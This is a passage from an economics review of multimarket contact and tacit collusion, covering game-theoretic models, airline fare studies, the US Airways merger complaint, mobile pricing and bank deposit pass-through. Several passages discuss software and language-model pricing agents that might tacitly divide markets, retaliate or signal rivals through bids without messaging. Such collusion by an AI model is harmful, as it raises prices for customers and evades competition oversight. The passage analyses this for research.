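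Proportional punishment is milder, but it doesn't encourage deliberate cheating. A firm that means to cheat does best to enter all of its rival's markets at once, and the rival then responds proportionally by entering all of the cheater's markets. Byford and Gans prove that firms earn at least as much under proportional punishment as under targeted punishment, and that proportional punishment is at least as easy to sustain. As far as they know, theirs was the first game-theoretic justification of proportional response in agreements that the parties must enforce themselves. With three or more firms, a general response can still deter cheating better because bystanders join in punishing the intruder, but then every mistake hurts the bystanders too.

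### Competition at the centre, division at the edges

Suppose two firms can sell in one large market, where each would earn 10 if they competed, and two small markets, each worth 1 to a monopolist. Neither firm can keep the large market to itself, because the other would earn at most 2 from the small markets but more than 10 by entering all three. If both firms sell in the large market whatever happens, its profits don't affect whether either enters the other's small market, so they can still take one small market each.

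Byford and Gans call this oligopolistic competition with a collusive fringe. Their example is beer and soft drinks, where producers compete hard in shops but sign exclusive deals with restaurant chains and sports venues. They acknowledge that exclusive deals have other explanations, so they propose a check. If a second seller could enter a small market and make a profit after its entry costs, competition can't explain why nobody does. The check is hard to apply because it requires estimating what two sellers would earn in a market that has only ever had one. But the model shows that vigorous competition in a main market is poor evidence of competition in the small markets around it.

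The firms might also jointly restrict output in the market they share. By a formula in the 2011 draft, if two Cournot firms each have one territory and do this in a third market of the same size, the δ they need to protect the territories falls from 0.80 to 0.70, because an invader would also lose its collusive profit in the shared market.

Byford and Gans also predict what they call predatory entry. Say firm 1 has a market that can support only one seller, and firm 2 has a market that can support two. Firm 1 would like to enter firm 2's market, while firm 2 would lose money in firm 1's. Firm 2 can nevertheless threaten to go in for one round and make both of them lose money there, in order to drive firm 1 back out of the market that could support both. (An Australian newspaper publisher's threat to expand into a rival's area led to the Rural Press case.)

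Suppose each monopoly is worth 1 per round, and two sellers would each earn 0.4 in firm 2's market but lose 0.2 in firm 1's. Firm 2's threat to enter firm 1's market temporarily deters firm 1 if δ is at least 0.5, and firm 2 will carry it out if δ is at least 0.25. A threat to stay for good would not be credible, because firm 2 would keep losing money there. Only firm 1 is holding back, since firm 2 would enter the other market only to punish.

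### Whether software agents fit the model

Many settings in which software agents compete have no separate entry stage. Lin and colleagues' agents chose quantities for both goods at once and saw the results afterwards, so an agent that returned to a good it had abandoned would have surprised its rival. The 2011 draft uses the term "lurking" for a firm in this position, which sells nothing in the market but can start at any moment.

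Surprise entry makes territories harder to sustain when agents compete on price, and easier when they compete on quantity. An agent that sets prices can take a rival's whole market for one round, which raises the critical discount factor for territories from almost zero back to 0.5. An agent that sets quantities finds the incumbent still producing a monopolist's full output, which leaves the entrant less room than if the incumbent had expected it and cut back. The entrant's one-round gain is 0.25 instead of 0.444, and the critical discount factor falls from 0.80 to 0.69. In the two-goods market, a surprise return earned 200 and the critical discount factor was 0.36. If the rival had seen the return and adjusted first, the returning agent would have earned about 356, and the critical discount factor would have been 0.5.

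Some platforms do make entry visible in advance. Iossa, Loertscher and colleagues (2020), in *Collusive Market Allocations*, study two suppliers that bid repeatedly for two buyers' contracts, including the case where suppliers must register before bidding and can see who else has registered. Colluding suppliers can then choose not to register for each other's contracts. If one of them does register, the other sees it and immediately bids competitively.

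Iossa and colleagues give formulas for the minimum discount factor, from one round of tenders to the next, that suppliers need to sustain this kind of collusion. If suppliers' costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and the buyer's maximum price, and the winner of a tender receives its own bid, the minimum is 0.86 without registration, 0.75 with it, and 0.5 if suppliers learn their costs only after registering. Iossa and colleagues prove that registration never makes this kind of collusion harder. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, also found that the details of registration can block some kinds of collusion or unintentionally help them. An agent marketplace that publishes which agents have signed up for which types of task would give agents the same kind of advance notice as registration gives suppliers.

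An agent may need only seconds to list a product, while a retailer needs months to open a shop. The model can still apply to agents, because it requires only that the incumbent can respond before the entrant has sold much. A pricing program that checks its rivals every few minutes can respond in time if customers arrive slowly, but an agent that relies on a weekly sales report can't. The limit on unequal territories holds at any discount factor, so it applies even to agents that respond almost instantly.

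Temporary punishments also require agents to return to markets they have left. Byford and Gans note that if leaving damages a firm's reputation and makes re-entry difficult, short punishments lose credibility and the firms must rely on permanent ones. An agent could be in this position if its operator removed its access to a type of task it had stopped doing. A Q-learning program that has almost stopped exploring may also fail to return, unless it has already learned to return when a rival intrudes.

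Language-model agents can at least consider going back to a market they have left. In one of Lin and colleagues' runs, an agent using GPT-4.1 reminded itself to watch for "competitor re-entry in B or sudden retaliation/expansion in A". Another, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saw its rival cut output of a good that the agent had abandoned, and wrote that this created an opportunity to return profitably. This agent treated its exit as reversible, but its reason was the opportunity and not any wish to punish, so the note is little evidence of whether it would retaliate.

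Byford and Gans don't model how a division begins, but they suggest that it could happen without coordination, for example when two chains expand from different parts of a country, meet in a few places and see what further expansion would cost them. Iossa and colleagues examine a more deliberate start, in which one supplier stops competing for one buyer and hopes the other supplier will reciprocate. Not bidding is an ambiguous signal, since the supplier's costs may have been too high. A bid at exactly the buyer's maximum price is clearer, because it shows that the supplier could have done the work and chose not to compete for it. Iossa and colleagues prove that starting the division this way is profitable if the suppliers could sustain it and can see each other's bids. If the buyer pays the winner its own bid and publishes neither the bids nor the winning price, the other supplier never notices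 the signal.

They also cite an apparent real case from 1967. After a spell of aggressive bidding for US government timber, a bidder named Vernon Morgan was surprised to find nobody bidding against him at a small sale. He decided "to experiment", and later that day he did not bid against a rival, which won the timber for little more than its appraised price. An agent that can see its rivals' bids could run the same experiment without messaging them.

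## Evidence from airlines and mobile telephony

US airlines meet one another on hundreds of routes, and the government publishes a sample of the tickets they sell, so economists can check whether fares vary with the number of routes airlines share. In *Living by the Golden-Rule*, Evans and Kessides (1994) studied the 1,000 largest US city-pair routes and found higher fares where the airlines also met on many other routes.

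The paper's title comes from testimony by Steven Elkins, a director at Northwest Airlines, reported in the Wall Street Journal in 1990. Northwest had cut fares on night flights from Minneapolis and other Midwestern cities to the West Coast because the planes had empty seats. Continental Airlines swiftly cut its own fares in markets important to Northwest. Elkins then told his pricing analysts in a memo, "We Will Live by the Golden Rule!" He testified that he didn't want them to start anything in another airline's market, for fear of how that airline might retaliate.

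### How much contact raises fares

Evans and Kessides counted the routes that each pair of airlines had in common. They then gave each route a contact score, which is the average of these counts over all the pairs of airlines flying it. Ciliberto and Williams, in *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, a 2012 working paper, used the same measure for 17 airlines and 6,366 markets from 2006 to 2008. They counted a one-way trip between two airports as a market, whether or not passengers changed planes on the way. For a market with F airlines, the score is

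average contact = (sum of shared markets over all pairs of airlines present) ÷ (F(F − 1)/2),

where F(F − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. In early 2007, American and Delta shared 855 markets, American and JetBlue 84, and Delta and JetBlue 132. A route flown by these three airlines therefore had a score of 357. If United had flown it instead of JetBlue, the score would have been 894.

At any one time, then, two routes have different scores only because different airlines fly them, which makes it hard to separate the effect of contact from the effect of which airlines are present. A route without a low-cost airline tends to have a high score, but its fares might be high simply because it has no low-cost airline. Evans and Kessides dealt with permanent differences between routes by comparing each route with itself over time. But a local boom could both raise fares and attract another large airline,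 and the higher fares would then look like an effect of contact.

Ciliberto and Williams looked at airport gates because access to them affects which airlines fly a route but doesn't respond to recent changes in demand. An airline needs gates to serve an airport, and it usually leases them for years. In 1990, a government survey of the 66 largest US airports found that 41% of gates had leases of more than 20 years and another 25% had leases of 11 to 20 years. When American tried to end its leases at Dallas Love Field early, the airport refused, and American had to pay until 2011.

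Ciliberto and Williams used gate records from 107 airports to predict each route's contact score from the shares of gates that the airlines held at both ends. They then estimated how fares varied with the predicted score. Economists call the gate shares an instrument in this method. The table shows the change in fares associated with 128 more shared markets, the difference Evans and Kessides found between routes at the 25th and 75th percentiles of contact.

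| Routes | Method | Change in fares |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 largest, Evans and Kessides | Same route over time | +5% |
| 1,000 largest, 2006–2008 | Same route over time | +3% |
| All markets, 2006–2008 | Same route over time | −0.2% |
| All markets except monopolies | Same route over time | +0.7% |
| All markets | Contact predicted from gates | +6.5% |
| All markets except monopolies | Contact predicted from gates | +8.5% |

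The negative figure is partly an artefact of how monopoly routes are scored. A route with only one airline has no pairs to average, so Ciliberto and Williams followed Evans and Kessides in giving it a score of zero. Monopoly routes also tend to have high fares, which pulls the estimate down. Leaving them out makes the effect positive but still small. Outside the largest routes, the case for a substantial fare effect therefore depends on the gate data.

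Gates are a valid instrument only if they affect fares solely through contact. Yet in an earlier version of the study, Ciliberto and Williams (2010) note that limited access to gates explains about half of the "hub premium", the extra fare that airlines charge at their hubs, the airports through which they route most of their connecting passengers. An airline that holds most of an airport's gates may be able to charge more because rivals can't get in. Ciliberto and Williams adjust for hubs and for the size of each airline's network at the airport, which should remove some of this problem but perhaps not all. Their gate data also cover a single year, so the method compares different routes and no longer follows the same route over time. Business travelers tend to pay more, but adding a measure of how many passengers travel on business hardly changed the estimate.

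Kim, Kim and Tan also found that multimarket contact goes with higher average fares and less variation in fares. The effects may extend beyond price. Bilotkach and Tabacco (2013), in *Multimarket Contact and Tacit Market Sharing Agreements*, cite two earlier airline studies in which greater contact went with longer delays and fewer flights.

### From competition to near-full cooperation

A rise in fares doesn't show how closely two airlines are cooperating. To estimate that, Ciliberto and Williams built a model of passengers' choices and airlines' costs in which each airline, when it sets a fare, gives some weight to its rival's profit. The weight works like κ in the study of hummus and coffee, from 0 for competition to 1 for full cooperation. Ciliberto and Williams let it depend on the number of markets the two airlines share, and estimated

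weight = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), where x = −3.167 + 5.785 × (shared markets ÷ 1,000).

| Pair, early 2007 | Shared markets | Weight on the rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Delta and Alaska | 35 | 0.05 |
| American and JetBlue | 84 | 0.06 |
| Delta and Southwest | 385 | 0.28 |
| Delta and AirTran | 455 | 0.37 |
| American and US Airways | 579 | 0.55 |
| American and Delta | 855 | 0.86 |
| Delta and US Airways | 1,150 | 0.97 |

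Delta and Alaska were in effect competing, while Delta and US Airways came close to full cooperation. The weight rises fastest at around 550 shared markets. If every pair of airlines on a route shared another 128 markets, fares would rise by 1% to 6% where contact was low or moderate, and hardly at all where it was already high. The increase would be larger where passengers switch easily between airlines, because competition was keeping fares down more on those routes.

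Assuming that firms compete can also inflate estimates of their costs. Ciliberto and Williams estimated that the median cost of carrying a passenger was $106 under that assumption, but $75 when they let the weight vary. The hummus and coffee estimates could have the same error.

The model's weakness is that only contact can change the weight. Ciliberto and Williams acknowledge that pairs of airlines may differ in other ways. This is a serious problem because, in their data, every pair that shared more than 455 markets consisted of two "legacy" carriers, the established network airlines (American, Continental, Delta, Northwest, United and US Airways). If legacy carriers competed gently with one another for some unrelated reason, such as having similar costs and customers, the model would attribute that to contact. The figure for Delta and AirTran also comes from the common curve, not from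 a separate measurement of how those two behaved, although Ciliberto and Williams note that both were defendants in a lawsuit alleging that they had cooperated on baggage fees.

### How airlines respond to a fare cut

Company documents give a closer view of the threats. In August 2013, the US Justice Department (2013) sued to block a merger between US Airways and American, alleging that legacy carriers used "cross-market initiatives" to discourage discounting. When one airline discounted fares on one route, a rival would respond by discounting another route where the first airline preferred a higher fare.

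In autumn 2009, US Airways lowered its fares and relaxed its ticket restrictions from Detroit, a Delta stronghold, to Philadelphia. Delta responded by doing the same from Boston to Washington, a US Airways stronghold. The head of US Airways' pricing team concluded, "We have more to lose in BOSWAS" (Boston to Washington), and thought the airline should abandon the Detroit changes. Airlines can respond quickly because a company they own gives them all real-time access to every published fare.

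This dispute was about fares on routes that both airlines already served, but the complaint also describes something closer to a sphere of influence. Where one legacy carrier flew nonstop, the others "generally respect the pricing of the non-stop carrier", in American's words. If American charged $800 for a nonstop round trip from Washington to Dallas, United and Delta would charge the same for a slower connecting trip. The Justice Department gave the same explanation that Edwards had given for large companies in general. If Delta undercut American on American's nonstop routes, American would probably do the same to Delta, and Delta would lose more than it had gained.

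US Airways was the exception because its hubs brought in less revenue from nonstop passengers, so it had less to lose from retaliation. It sold connecting flights for up to 40% less than other airlines' nonstop fares. On one day in August 2013, American charged $740 for a nonstop round trip from Miami to Cincinnati, and US Airways charged $269 less for a trip with a stop. Delta and United charged more than American for their connecting trips. The other airlines retaliated, but not enough to make US Airways stop. From Charlotte to Syracuse, for example, US Airways charged $685 for a nonstop flight, while Delta and United offered connecting flights for $375 and $395. American's analysts predicted in 2012 that the merged airline would have to drop the discounts, because Delta and United could then retaliate on American's large nonstop routes.

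This contrast between US Airways and the others is stronger evidence for the mechanism than an average effect on fares would be. US Airways had the least to lose at home and held back least from discounting, as the model of pooled markets would predict. But the comparison isn't clean, because US Airways also needed connecting passengers more than the others did and so had more to gain from discounting. The claims also never went to trial. The Justice Department's case page for *U.S., et al. v. US Airways Group, Inc. and AMR Corporation* lists a proposed settlement from November 2013 and a final judgment from April 2014.

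### Coordinating prices in mobile telephony

Fear of retaliation gives companies a reason to compete less aggressively, but they still have to settle on a price. Busse (2000), in *Multimarket Contact and Price Coordination in the Cellular Telephone Industry*, studied how companies did this and found a pattern of mobile operators using matching price schedules in different markets. This practice raised prices by about 7–10%, and none of the several non-cooperative explanations she considered could account for the pattern.

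Charging the same prices in every city could help operators coordinate, because rivals have only one schedule to follow and an operator can't easily disguise a price cut as a response to local conditions. Bilotkach and Tabacco interpret Busse's result as price signalling, in which contact helps companies coordinate and also makes punishment harsher.

US regulators had left mobile prices largely alone because they believed that two operators in a market would compete enough to keep prices down. *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies* (Parker and Röller) tested that belief and found prices significantly above what two competing firms would charge. Contact across markets and cross-ownership, where rivals hold stakes in the same businesses, were both important factors. A company that owns part of a rival loses some of its own money when it undercuts that rival, even if the rival never retaliates. Like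 most of the airline evidence, this study concerns prices in markets where both rivals were already selling.

### Do airlines divide routes between them?

Large US airlines haven't divided the country by staying out of one another's markets. Yan (2024), *Multimarket Contact, Merger, and Airline Collusion*, an undergraduate thesis using ticket data up to mid-2023, finds that American served 5,677 of Delta's 9,311 markets in the second quarter of 2023. Allegiant Air served 1,065 markets and shared no more than 88 of them with any other single airline in the sample. This apparent division is weak evidence of forbearance, because Allegiant and its rivals share too few markets to pose much of a threat to each other, and the larger airlines may simply not want its routes.

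If there are territories, then, they are mostly routes that one airline dominates while its rivals keep a small share. Gimeno studied how such positions could sustain one another. A simple count of shared routes weights them equally, but a route from an airline's hub matters much more to that airline than to a rival with a few passengers on it. The rival can therefore cut fares there and lose far less than the dominant airline does. Gimeno calls the rival's small position a foothold, and the airlines in his study used the threat of such fare cuts to protect their own hubs.

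An airline that gave up its foothold in a rival's hub would lose its quickest means of retaliation, unless it could return almost at once. In Byford and Gans's model, by contrast, firms can stay out of each other's markets altogether, because each can enter the other's market in the next round. Whether parties keep footholds or stay out completely may therefore depend on how fast they can enter. Software agents that can start serving a new market within minutes need footholds less than airlines do.

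Baum and Korn (1996), in *Competitive dynamics of interfirm rivalry*, studied market entry and exit among commuter airlines in California from 1979 to 1984. They separated the overlap between an airline's markets and those of its competitors, which measures how much they could compete, from multimarket contact, which measures how much they could hold back. The two tend to rise together, but entry and exit were more frequent with more overlap and less frequent with more multimarket contact.

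In a 1999 study of pairs of airlines, Baum and Korn found that as two airlines came to share more markets, they entered and left each other's markets more often up to a point, then less often. One explanation is that airlines with few shared markets have little to fear from each other, while each new entry gives the entrant a foothold, and that deterrence begins only when both have enough footholds. If AI agents followed the same course, frequent invasions early in an experiment would not rule out their dividing the domains later.

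Bilotkach and Tabacco tested whether airlines divide routes among themselves, using data on about 8,300 airport pairs from 2003 to 2008. They didn't expect airlines to leave a market entirely. They imagined that at an airport like Tucson, which is no airline's hub, American might dominate travel to Boston while Delta dominates travel to Washington. If contact supports such an arrangement, routes should become more concentrated as contact grows. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 for two equal airlines and 1 for a monopoly. Ordinary price collusion has no clear predicted effect on this index.

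Across all routes, Bilotkach and Tabacco found instead that more contact went with less concentration. The relationship became positive only on routes with an HHI below about 0.35 to 0.4, where at least three airlines usually compete. On routes below 0.3, doubling contact raised the HHI by about 3.5%. It also raised fares by 1.2% to 2.75%, depending on the routes included. They conclude that airlines build up small positions on concentrated routes and use the resulting contact to soften competition elsewhere, which would fit Gimeno's account of footholds.

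The negative result has a simpler explanation, however. Their measure adds up an airline's contacts with all its rivals on a route, so it tends to rise when another airline enters, and entry also lowers concentration. They tried to correct for this by predicting contact from the size of the airlines' networks, but they also sorted the routes by concentration, the outcome they wanted to explain, which can distort the estimates within each group.

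Even taken at face value, the positive effect is tiny. In Bilotkach and Tabacco's illustration, one airline has 40% of a route and three others have 20% each, for an HHI of 0.28. Doubling contact raises the HHI to about 0.29. They calculate that the leader's share would grow to about 53%, but that would give an HHI of 0.35. For an HHI of 0.29, the leader's share only has to grow to about 42%. The effect is therefore even smaller than they calculated, and they already thought it too small to worry policy-makers.

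### Explanations that need no threat

*The Competitive Effect of Multimarket Contact* (Arie, Markovich and Varela, 2012) raises the most damaging objection to the fare evidence by showing that contact can change prices even if no firm ever thinks about retaliation. In the paper's model, two airlines first decide how many seats to buy in total and then allocate them to routes, some of which they share and some of which are served by only one of them.

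If airline B puts more seats on a shared route, fares there fall, and airline A moves some of its seats to its private routes, where they now earn more. B can anticipate this, which gives it a reason to buy more seats and displace A's from the shared route. The more private routes A has, the more readily it moves its seats, and the more seats B adds.

If a larger part of both airlines' business is on shared routes, each has fewer other routes to move its seats to. Each is then less willing to cut seats on a shared route when its rival adds them, and each gains less by adding seats itself. Output on the shared routes can therefore fall and fares can rise, even though both airlines are only maximising their own current profit. When private routes make up most of the business, more contact can instead raise output and lower fares. In the model, changes in contact alter the quantity a firm supplies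 in a market by as much as 50%.

Contact can therefore raise fares in two ways. Under mutual forbearance, it moves a market away from normal competition towards collusion. In the model of Arie and colleagues, firms with many private markets compete unusually hard, and more contact brings them back towards normal competition. A researcher who observes only fares and contact could mistake either process for the other.

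Arie and colleagues also found some support for their model in airline data. When demand on an airline's private routes rose by one standard deviation, its rival's share of each shared route rose by 1.1 percentage points, which theories of forbearance don't predict. But they concede that their data can't establish which of the two processes accounts for the effects of contact on airlines, and both could contribute. The same difficulty could arise with AI agents. If each agent can handle only a fixed number of requests, it will move its effort away from tasks that competition has made less rewarding, so two such agents could end up handling different tasks without either responding to a threat.

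Seat allocation is a weaker explanation for Delta's response on the Boston–Washington route. Delta cut fares on a route where US Airways had more to lose, rather than moving seats away from the route US Airways had attacked. US Airways' pricing staff named that loss as their reason for backing down. Northwest's memo also gives retaliation as the reason for restraint. These documents show that some airlines sometimes behaved as Edwards described, but they are few and became public because of lawsuits, so they can't show how common the practice is.

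Hubs are another reason airlines may have separate territories without any forbearance. An airline that gathers passengers at one airport can fill larger planes and offer more connections, and a second airline usually gains little by building a hub in the same place. Bilotkach and Tabacco therefore warn against treating the lack of nonstop competition as evidence of a tacit division, and note that only five US airports served as hubs for two airlines. *Multimarket Contact, Economies of Scope, and Firm Performance* (1999) distinguishes the savings an airline gets from serving many connected markets from the softer rivalry that comes from meeting the same competitors in them, and reports the best results for airlines that had both.

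Hub costs are a better explanation of which airline dominates a route than of the fares on it, as was true of the cost advantage in the earlier example with two home markets. Delta had good reasons not to build a hub in Dallas, but they don't explain why it would charge as much for the connecting Washington–Dallas flight in the complaint as American charged for a nonstop one.

Contact may reduce airlines' costs. Stoer, in a master's thesis, cites a 2015 study by Van Reeven and Pennings in which airlines that met in many markets sometimes shared resources on the ground. This cooperation can lower fares, while forbearance can raise them, so the average effect of contact on fares may understate both.

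### What mergers add

A merger changes how many markets the merged airline shares with each rival, but it doesn't directly change how many markets two airlines outside the merger share. If contact matters, the merged airline and its rivals should cooperate more, while pairs of airlines outside the merger should change less.

Bilotkach and Tabacco report an earlier finding by Bilotkach that the 2005 merger of US Airways and America West softened competition across the industry by increasing contact, although the effect didn't last. Ciliberto and Williams expected the added contact from a merger between two legacy carriers to do little harm, because those airlines were already cooperating almost fully. They thought more contact between legacy and low-cost carriers would raise fares much more.

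Yan used ticket data from 1993 to mid-2023 to test the effect of mergers, treating a smaller gap between two airlines' fares on the same route as a sign of closer cooperation. As in the earlier studies, airlines with more contact charged more similar fares. Yan found no direct evidence that mergers increased collusion between airlines outside the merger. But during and after a merger, the merged airline and an outsider appeared more likely to collude than two outsiders.

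That is roughly the pattern one would expect if contact mattered. One would also expect it if airlines were more cautious around a larger rival, because a merger increases both an airline's size and its contact with other airlines.

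## Evidence from banking

Most people bank near home, so each town or county is a separate market for deposits, and a large bank may have branches in hundreds of these markets. Since the 1970s, economists have used these local markets to test whether banks that meet in many places compete less, with conflicting results. They have also found that many banks pay nearly the same interest rate at every branch, which makes it hard for a bank to punish a rival in just one town.

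### The early studies

Arnold Heggestad and Stephen Rhoades published the first test in 1978. They studied 187 local markets in the United States and found signs of cooperation where banks met in more places. In a 1976 study of city markets, which Whalen (2000) describes in *Interstate Banking, Branching, Organization Size, and Market Rivalry*, they had measured rivalry by counting how often the three largest banks changed places in the ranking and how often a bank ranked fourth to tenth rose into the top three. They took few changes to mean little rivalry. But a ranking can also stay the same because the leader is far ahead, so they repeated the analysis with changes in market shares.

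Rhoades and Heggestad returned to multimarket contact in *Multimarket Interdependence and Performance in Banking* (1985), where they called the results to date mixed and counted their own 1978 study among the supporting ones. In *Multipoint Competition, Mutual Forbearance and Entry into Geographic Markets* (2002), Fuentelsaz and Gómez list the 1985 study among those that found more contact associated with less forbearance.

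Economists usually remember Loretta Mester's 1987 study of savings and loan associations as showing that contact increases competition. Coble's *Multimarket Contact in Banking Competition in the United States* (2017) summarizes the result more narrowly, saying that competition was stronger where many contacts coincided with high concentration. This fits the theory poorly, because concentrated markets should give firms the most slack to use elsewhere. Reviewers don't always agree about what the early studies found. Fuentelsaz and Gómez count a 1985 study by Donald Alexander as negative, while Coble calls its evidence mixed.

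One explanation for the conflict, which Fuentelsaz and Gómez take from Gimeno, is that the earliest studies compared different markets at one point in time, while later ones followed markets over several years. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Whalen also followed markets over time and found more rivalry where large multistate banks held more of the deposits. His study covered every US urban market from 1995 to 1999, just after Congress had made it easier for banks to branch across state lines, and measured rivalry by how often the top three banks changed rank. The effect was stronger in concentrated markets. But the presence of large outside banks isn't the same as contact between them, and a newcomer that takes customers from established local banks will also change the ranking.

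Studies of Italy conflict too. *The Italian Banking Structure in the 1990s* (De Bonis and Ferrando, 2000) looked at how the largest banks' loan shares and interest rates changed in each province from 1990 to 1996, and found no evidence that contact reduces competition. *Multimarket contact, competition and pricing in banking* (Coccorese and Pellecchia, 2013) used regional totals for 1997 to 2009 and found that banks' prices were further above their costs where contact was greater.

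### How much of a rate rise reaches depositors

*Many Markets Make Good Neighbors* (Hatfield and Wallen, 2021), a working paper on US deposits from 2001 to 2020, measures competition more directly. When the Federal Reserve raises the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight, banks earn more on the money their customers deposit. Pass-through is the share of the rise that depositors receive. If the federal funds rate goes up by one percentage point and a bank's savings rate goes up by 0.2 points, pass-through is 20%. Banks that compete hard for deposits pass on more. Because the rise reaches every county at the same time, differences in pass-through between counties can reveal differences in competition.

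Hatfield and Wallen studied regional and national banks, since a bank with branches in only one place can't meet anyone elsewhere. For each pair of banks, they calculated

contact = sum over all counties of √(share of the first bank's deposits held there × share of the second bank's deposits held there) × the county's HHI.

Multiplying by the HHI gives more weight to concentrated counties, where both banks have more profit to lose from a price war. JP Morgan and Wells Fargo scored 0.053 in 2005, when JP Morgan operated mainly in the north-east and Wells Fargo mainly on the West Coast. By 2018, after each had bought a large bank on the other side of the country, they scored 0.104. A county's score is the average over all pairs of banks there, weighted by their deposits.

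The study's theory applies the pooling of slack across markets to mergers. Hatfield and Wallen imagine one market with two banks and another with five, and a discount factor of 7/9, or 0.778. Five banks need at least 0.8 to sustain monopoly profits, so the second market is competitive. Then one of the two banks in the first market buys one of the five in the second. The buyer cuts its share of the second market to 1/9 and leaves 2/9 to each of the other four, which is just enough to stop them from cheating, and both markets can then sustain monopoly profits. This works even if the first market is only a fifth the size of the second. Neither market has become more concentrated, so a regulator who looks only at local concentration would see no reason to object.

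Average pass-through was 22% in the tenth of counties with the least contact and 13% in the tenth with the most. The two groups could differ for many other reasons, so Hatfield and Wallen added fixed effects, which are separate adjustments for each bank or place. With one for every bank in every quarter, for example, the estimate uses only differences between branches of the same bank. This matters because a bank with few good loans to make has little use for deposits and pays less for them. If such banks operated in high-contact counties, the effect of contact would look larger than it is. The method assumes that a bank can use deposits from any branch to make loans anywhere.

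The table shows how the gap depends on these adjustments. Every row after the first compares the 10th and 90th percentiles of contact. The third and fifth figures come from applying the study's coefficients to the same ranges of contact.

| Comparison | Adjusted for | Gap in pass-through (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest tenth of counties | Nothing | 9 |
| Branches of the same bank | Bank and state, each quarter | 3.73 |
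| Branches of the same bank | Bank, each quarter | 1.7 |
| Banks in the same county | County, each quarter; bank, in two broad periods | 6.86 |
| Banks with more or less contact of their own | Bank, each quarter | 2.0 |

The same-county comparison works because banks in one county can differ widely in how much contact they have with other banks. In Travis County, Texas, in 2020, JP Morgan's contact with the other large banks was twice that of Wells Fargo. Comparing such banks removes the effect of anything that touches the whole county, such as a local boom. But the estimate of a 6.86-point gap controls least for differences between the banks themselves. Hatfield and Wallen had too few observations to adjust for each bank in each quarter, so they adjusted only for whether interest rates were near zero at the time. A change in one bank's need for deposits could therefore account for part of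 the gap. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 13 points. In all the comparisons, more contact goes with lower pass-through, so the evidence for that link is stronger than the evidence for its size.

### Two headline figures

Hatfield and Wallen also express the effect as a rise in concentration. They calculate that without any contact, the average county's HHI would have to rise from 0.25 to 0.51 for banks to pass on as little as they do. That rise is roughly equivalent to going from four equal-sized banks to two.

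The figure combines two estimates made in different ways. Multiplying average contact of 0.0564 by its coefficient of 0.438 gives a 2.5-point reduction in pass-through, and dividing that by 0.096, the coefficient for HHI, gives the extra 0.26 of concentration. But the contact coefficient comes from a comparison within banks and states, while the HHI coefficient comes from one without either adjustment. With both adjustments, the HHI coefficient falls to 0.031 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The equivalent HHI would then be above 1, which is impossible. So contact predicts pass-through better than local concentration does in these data, but the claim that it doubles concentration deserves little weight.

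They also say that contact explains about 20% of the variation in pass-through between branches. They get this figure by dividing the 9-point gap between low-contact and high-contact counties by the 48-point gap between branches with low and high pass-through. Economists usually use "variation explained" to mean the share of variance. If the two quantities had similar distributions, that share would be the square of this ratio, or less than 4%.

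Pass-through to deposit rates fell from 36% in 2001–2006 to 4% in 2010–2020, even though average local concentration fell slightly. Contact between banks across markets rose by about 60%. But the federal funds rate was close to zero from 2009 to 2015, so for much of the later period there was hardly any change to pass on. In *Geographic Funding Risk and Market Power in Deposit Markets*, Morelli, Moretti and Venkateswaran (2025) fitted a model to detailed bank data and concluded that recent consolidation had changed banks' margins on deposits only modestly.

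### Lending together

Banks that compete for deposits may also lend together. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one borrower, and a lead bank chooses the others. Hatfield and Wallen matched deposit records to syndicated loans from 1994 to 2020. In a given year, a pair of banks had a 16.5% chance of lending together. When a pair went from sharing no deposit market to sharing at least one, the chance rose by 8.8 percentage points.

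Hatfield and Wallen suggest that restraint in deposits supports collusion in lending. But joint lending is a normal way to spread risk, and banks may simply prefer partners they know. Hatfield and Wallen reply that once two banks have met, further contact should give them more reason to collude but not teach them more about each other. Among pairs that already shared a deposit market, more contact did go with more joint lending, by 1.7 points for a typical difference in contact. This reply is only partly convincing, because a bank could easily learn more about a rival it meets in fifty counties than about one it meets in two. The finding is more useful as a reminder that banks that share deposit markets also have other business together, where each could reward or punish the other.

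### One rate for every branch

All of this assumes that a bank can act differently in different places. Granja and Paixão (2021), in *Market Concentration and Uniform Pricing*, found that differences between banks explain 93% of the variation in advertised deposit rates across US branches, leaving less than 7% within banks. The county a branch is in explains less than a quarter of the variation.

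Mergers show how strong the habit is. When a bank bought a branch, the branch's rate moved up or down towards the buyer's usual rate, with between a third and a half of the movement coming in the first month. Rates fell by about 0.28 percentage points on average at the fifth of branches that had paid the most relative to their buyer, and rose by 0.20 at the fifth that had paid the least. The expected change in local concentration had much less effect on rates.

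The cost of retaliation is a problem for the theory of forbearance, because a threat to retaliate works only if the bank would want to carry it out. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of savings in each of 100 counties, and a rival raises its rate in one of them. If the bank can respond in that county alone, paying an extra half percentage point on its existing deposits costs it $0.5 million a year. If it pays one rate everywhere, the same response costs $50 million, nearly all of it in counties where the rival hasn't raised its rate. It seems doubtful that the bank would want to retaliate at that cost.

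If the rival also pays one rate everywhere, it can't attack in a single county. Each bank then has one decision to make, as if they met in one large market, and there is no slack to move between counties. A bank may keep its rate low even if it doesn't fear retaliation, because raising it to win customers in one county means paying more to existing depositors in all the others. To an economist comparing counties, this would look much like forbearance. It could explain part of the 9-point gap if banks with uniform rates are more common in high-contact counties.

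Uniform pricing can't explain the gap between branches of the same bank, though, because a bank that paid the same rate everywhere would have no such gap. Hatfield and Wallen needed rates that varied within a bank, so they studied money market accounts, a kind of savings account, and left out the 12-month certificates of deposit on which Granja and Paixão had found nearly uniform rates. They also used only branches that set their own rates. In mid-2020, their data had 799 such branches for 146 banks, or five or six per bank, although the banks operated in 2,019 counties. Their result therefore applies to the part of banking where banks can retaliate locally.

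Researchers have disagreed about how large that part is in a dispute over local concentration. Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl found in 2017 that banks in concentrated counties pass on less of a rate rise. In *A note on Begenau and Stafford* (2022), they describe their critics' objection that most branches copy their rate from another branch and so can't exploit local conditions. *Response to Begenau and Stafford (2023)* (2024) reports that adding these follower branches cuts the estimated effect of concentration from 0.06 to 0.02. Its explanation is that the rate is the same throughout a group of linked branches while concentration differs between counties, so a bank should respond to average conditions across the group.

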